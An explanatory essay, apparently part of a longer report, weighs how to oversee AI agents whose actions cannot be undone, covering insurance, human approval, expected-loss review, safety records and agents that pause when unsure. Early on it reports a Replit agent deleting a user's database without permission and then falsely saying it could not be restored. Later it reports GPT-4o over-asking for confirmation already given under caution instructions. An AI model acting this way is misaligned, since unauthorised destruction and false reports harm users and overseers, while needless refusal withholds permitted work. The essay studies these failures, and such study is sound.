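Data can be even easier to restore, but only if someone has backed it up. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database without his permission. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that the agent then told Lemkin the data could not be restored. In fact, it was restored from Replit's saved checkpoints. Replit has since made the agent search its documentation before answering questions about restoring data.

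An agent can therefore misjudge whether its own actions are reversible. Lemkin's agent underestimated what could be undone, but the opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly concludes a backup exists may delete data more freely. Deleting a database also differs from making a payment because a company can back up its own data without asking anyone, whereas a wallet owner can't arrange in advance for a stranger to return money. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for rewinding agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

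Messages have no equivalent of a dollar limit. A cap on the number of emails an agent sends counts an email that gives the wrong customer a meeting time the same as one that reveals another customer's medical history. Changing a leaked password can stop further harm, but a medical history can't be changed, so the best protection is to keep such files away from agents that don't need them.

When an agent drives a car, treats a patient or controls a weapon, its mistakes often harm someone who didn't choose to use it. A wallet's owner can decide that occasionally losing $200 is worth the convenience, but a pedestrian hasn't agreed to the risk of being hit by a car. A patient may have agreed to a treatment, but probably not to a wrong dose. A weapon that hits the wrong target may also provoke retaliation, and limits on the weapon itself don't cap the harm from retaliation.

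### What an insurer would need

Insurance replaces a rare large loss with small regular premiums, but an insurer has to be able to price the risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) states that no insurer yet has a history of settled claims for AI agents. It argues that a general-purpose agent is uninsurable by itself because its past jobs are a poor guide to the next one. An insurer can price cover for an agent only if the agent has a defined role, limited permissions and a record of similar work.

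Even then, many agents may fail together. Let *q* be the chance that a faulty model update affects every insured agent in a given year, *S* the average claim per agent in such a year, and *I* the average claim in an ordinary year. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of agents grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²

instead of falling to zero. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, with a 1% chance of a bad update, claims of $1,000 per agent if it happens and $10 otherwise. The average claim is about $20, so premiums at that price bring in $200,000 a year. One bad update would cost $10 million. Covering more agents of the same kind doesn't help, because they would all fail in the same year.

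The same concern applies to a fleet of cars that share software. Human drivers make mistakes too, but a faulty update could cause every car in the fleet to start making the same mistake overnight.

### Requiring approval for every irreversible action

The most cautious policy is for a person to approve each irreversible action before the agent takes it. Official guidance comes close to this. Singapore announced its framework for AI agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework treats reversibility as one factor in how much harm an agent can do. It recommends human approval at important checkpoints, and its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

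The guidance is less strict than that list suggests. It describes one arrangement in which only payments above a set amount need approval, and it says that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly argues that, under European law, companies need a way to intervene before or during an irreversible action if reviewing it afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A wrong dose could easily pose such a risk, but a $200 payment to the wrong contractor rarely would.

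How much human approval the policy requires depends on the agent's work. At the rate in Anthropic's sample, a person would approve about eight calls in every 1,000, few enough to read properly. An agent that only makes blockchain payments would need approval for every payment.

Approval doesn't make an action easier to undo because, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, reversibility depends on the action and not on how it is authorised. In the earlier formula, approval lowers the error rate, *p*, but doesn't change the recovery fraction, *r*, so it helps only if the reviewer notices mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposed way for financial firms to classify agents, rates a fully autonomous agent that can only read data as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. That ranking is based only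 on what each can do, and the proposal adds that access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent considerably riskier.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that somebody who reviews every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. IMDA suggests detecting this by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action. A low rate may mean that they approve everything without reading, but it may also mean that the agent rarely errs. If the error rate is 0.1%, a perfect reviewer rejects one payment in 1,000. Planting deliberate mistakes, as suggested earlier for wallets, is a better test.

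Anthropic opposes rules that require a human to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It cites data from Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same increase in experience, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, which Anthropic takes as a sign that experienced users are still watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

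Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals. Interrupting an agent also works much better for code than for payments, because a programmer can usually restore a file after a bad edit, while an owner who interrupts after a final payment has already lost the money. Moreover, Anthropic objects to approving every action, which is far more burdensome than approving the 0.8% that nobody can undo.

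A person can instead approve limits for a whole batch of actions. In another of IMDA's cases, Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that sets which records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer. Protected hardware blocks anything outside them. An error within those limits could still go through, but the director knows the largest possible loss in advance.

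### Granting authority according to expected loss

Xu and colleagues propose reviewing an action only when the review reduces the expected loss by at least the cost of the review. This generalizes the earlier threshold for checking payments. Under this rule, an agent can buy one cent's worth of weather data without review, even though the payment is final, but a reversible change that would shut down a factory for a day needs review.

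They tested such controls on records of 1,000 real coding tasks and reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They used fixed rules to assign a dollar loss to each record rather than measuring actual losses, so the result shows how the method behaves if those amounts are about right.

For payments, the owner knows the amount at stake. For other actions, estimates of how likely a mistake is and how much it would cost can be little better than guesses. Suppose an agent sends emails on behalf of a clinic, and once in 100,000 emails it attaches a patient's file by mistake, which costs the clinic $50,000. The expected loss is 50 cents per email, the same as the cost of a 30-second check that catches every such mistake. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 and the clinic should check every email. If it is one in a million, the expected loss is five cents and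 checking costs more than it saves. A clinic that has sent 20,000 emails without an incident can't tell whether the rate is one in 100,000 or one in a million, and can't quite rule out one in 10,000.

Xu and colleagues measure loss as what a customer could claim under an insurance contract. If a patient never learns that a stranger has read their file, there may be no claim, and the leak would then add nothing to the total. Owners who count only their own costs will also make the mistake of leaving out harm to others, unless the law makes them pay for it.

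Averages are also a poor guide to very large, very rare harms. Nobody can treat the accidental use of a weapon against a crowd as a routine operating expense, however low the average harm is.

### Granting authority on a safety record

An owner can measure the risk instead of estimating it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an independent body could issue certificates describing how an agent behaves.

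Driverless cars are the best test of this approach. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provides more than half a million rides a week. Nobody approves each turn, and a crash can't be undone. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own figures for more than 270 million miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse.

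If those figures are even roughly right, requiring human approval for every irreversible action would take self-driving cars off the road, and more people would get hurt because they would drive themselves instead. Refusing authority to a machine often leaves that authority with a person who also makes irreversible mistakes, and the strict version of the approval rule doesn't account for this.

An independent study broadly supports the company. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American insurance-industry research institute, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The study compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not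 in Texas*. Austin was the exception. Streetsblog USA (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, although differences in what counts as a reportable crash may explain part of that gap.

A system with a good average safety record can still fail in particular situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo had paused its freeway service after similar incidents in May, but the fixes it made then had not been enough. California still allowed the cars on city streets, where they had most of their experience. A safety record seems best used to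 justify permission for particular conditions, which a regulator can withdraw without banning everything else.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo's software keeps changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current version. He also thinks the cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if the service is to expand. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association objects in the group's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Adkins has the better argument about whether to allow the cars, since any real reduction in injuries is worth having. But some extra margin of safety is sensible, because one bad update could affect the whole fleet.

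Payments differ from driving in ways that make a record both easier and harder to use:

- A payment can usually wait for an answer. A car that stops on a freeway to ask a question creates a new danger.
- A crash is hard to miss, while a payment to the wrong contractor looks like any other.
- Researchers know roughly how often people crash. None of the evidence on agents' payments includes a similar figure for how often human clerks pay the wrong person.

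Waymo's cars can drive with nobody in the driver's seat, but remote staff can step in when a car has trouble, and regulators approve where the company may operate. People approve a type of driving in a particular place rather than each turn.

The rarer the harm, the more evidence is needed. As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes *n* independent actions without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that an agent misdirects fewer than one payment in 10,000, its owner would need 30,000 correct payments in a row. If each payment were one cent, the test would put only $300 at risk, but an agent that handles tiny purchases well may still mishandle large invoices. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 80 million miles, so showing that an agent has a lower death rate would take about 240 million miles without a death. Nobody could responsibly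 collect such a record for weapons in real use.

### Agents that stop when they are unsure

An agent could also avoid some irreversible mistakes by recognising when it doesn't know enough to act. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that current tests discourage this. In one database test, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that checked it. An agent that stops to ask may run out of steps and score zero.

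They want agents to pause when a required detail is missing, when the agent can't confirm something it is relying on, or when nobody has clearly approved a major step. The agent should say what is missing and then ask, check once, or hand the task to a person. For example, if somebody tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", it should ask which Sarah and how much.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tried this with seven models in 144 simulated scenarios about personnel records and computer systems. The agent should pause in 120 of them and has everything it needs to proceed in the other 24. The models ran with no special policy, with written instructions to be careful, or with separate software that checked each action before it happened. In the table, the first number is the share of unsafe actions blocked and the second is the share of authorised tasks completed.

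| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With written instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The separate checks did much better, though they made Llama less useful than it had been with no policy. With so few authorised tasks, each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points. The researchers also built the checks around the same three situations as the scenarios, so the results probably overstate how well the checks work.

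Such checks would probably have stopped Replit's agent, since nobody had approved the deletion. They would help less with the $200 invoice. The owner did ask the agent to pay, and the agent has an amount and an address, so nothing appears to be missing and the agent isn't unsure, even though the address is wrong. Catching that mistake would take an added check that compares the agent's address with the one on the invoice.

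Agents already stop themselves fairly often. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of the times it stops itself, it does so to ask for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

Pausing also delays work, especially when the person who has to answer is asleep. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests that an agent should continue any work that doesn't depend on the paused action. An agent waiting for its owner to confirm a designer's payment address could still book a hotel and answer email, then pay the designer once the owner confirms in the morning.
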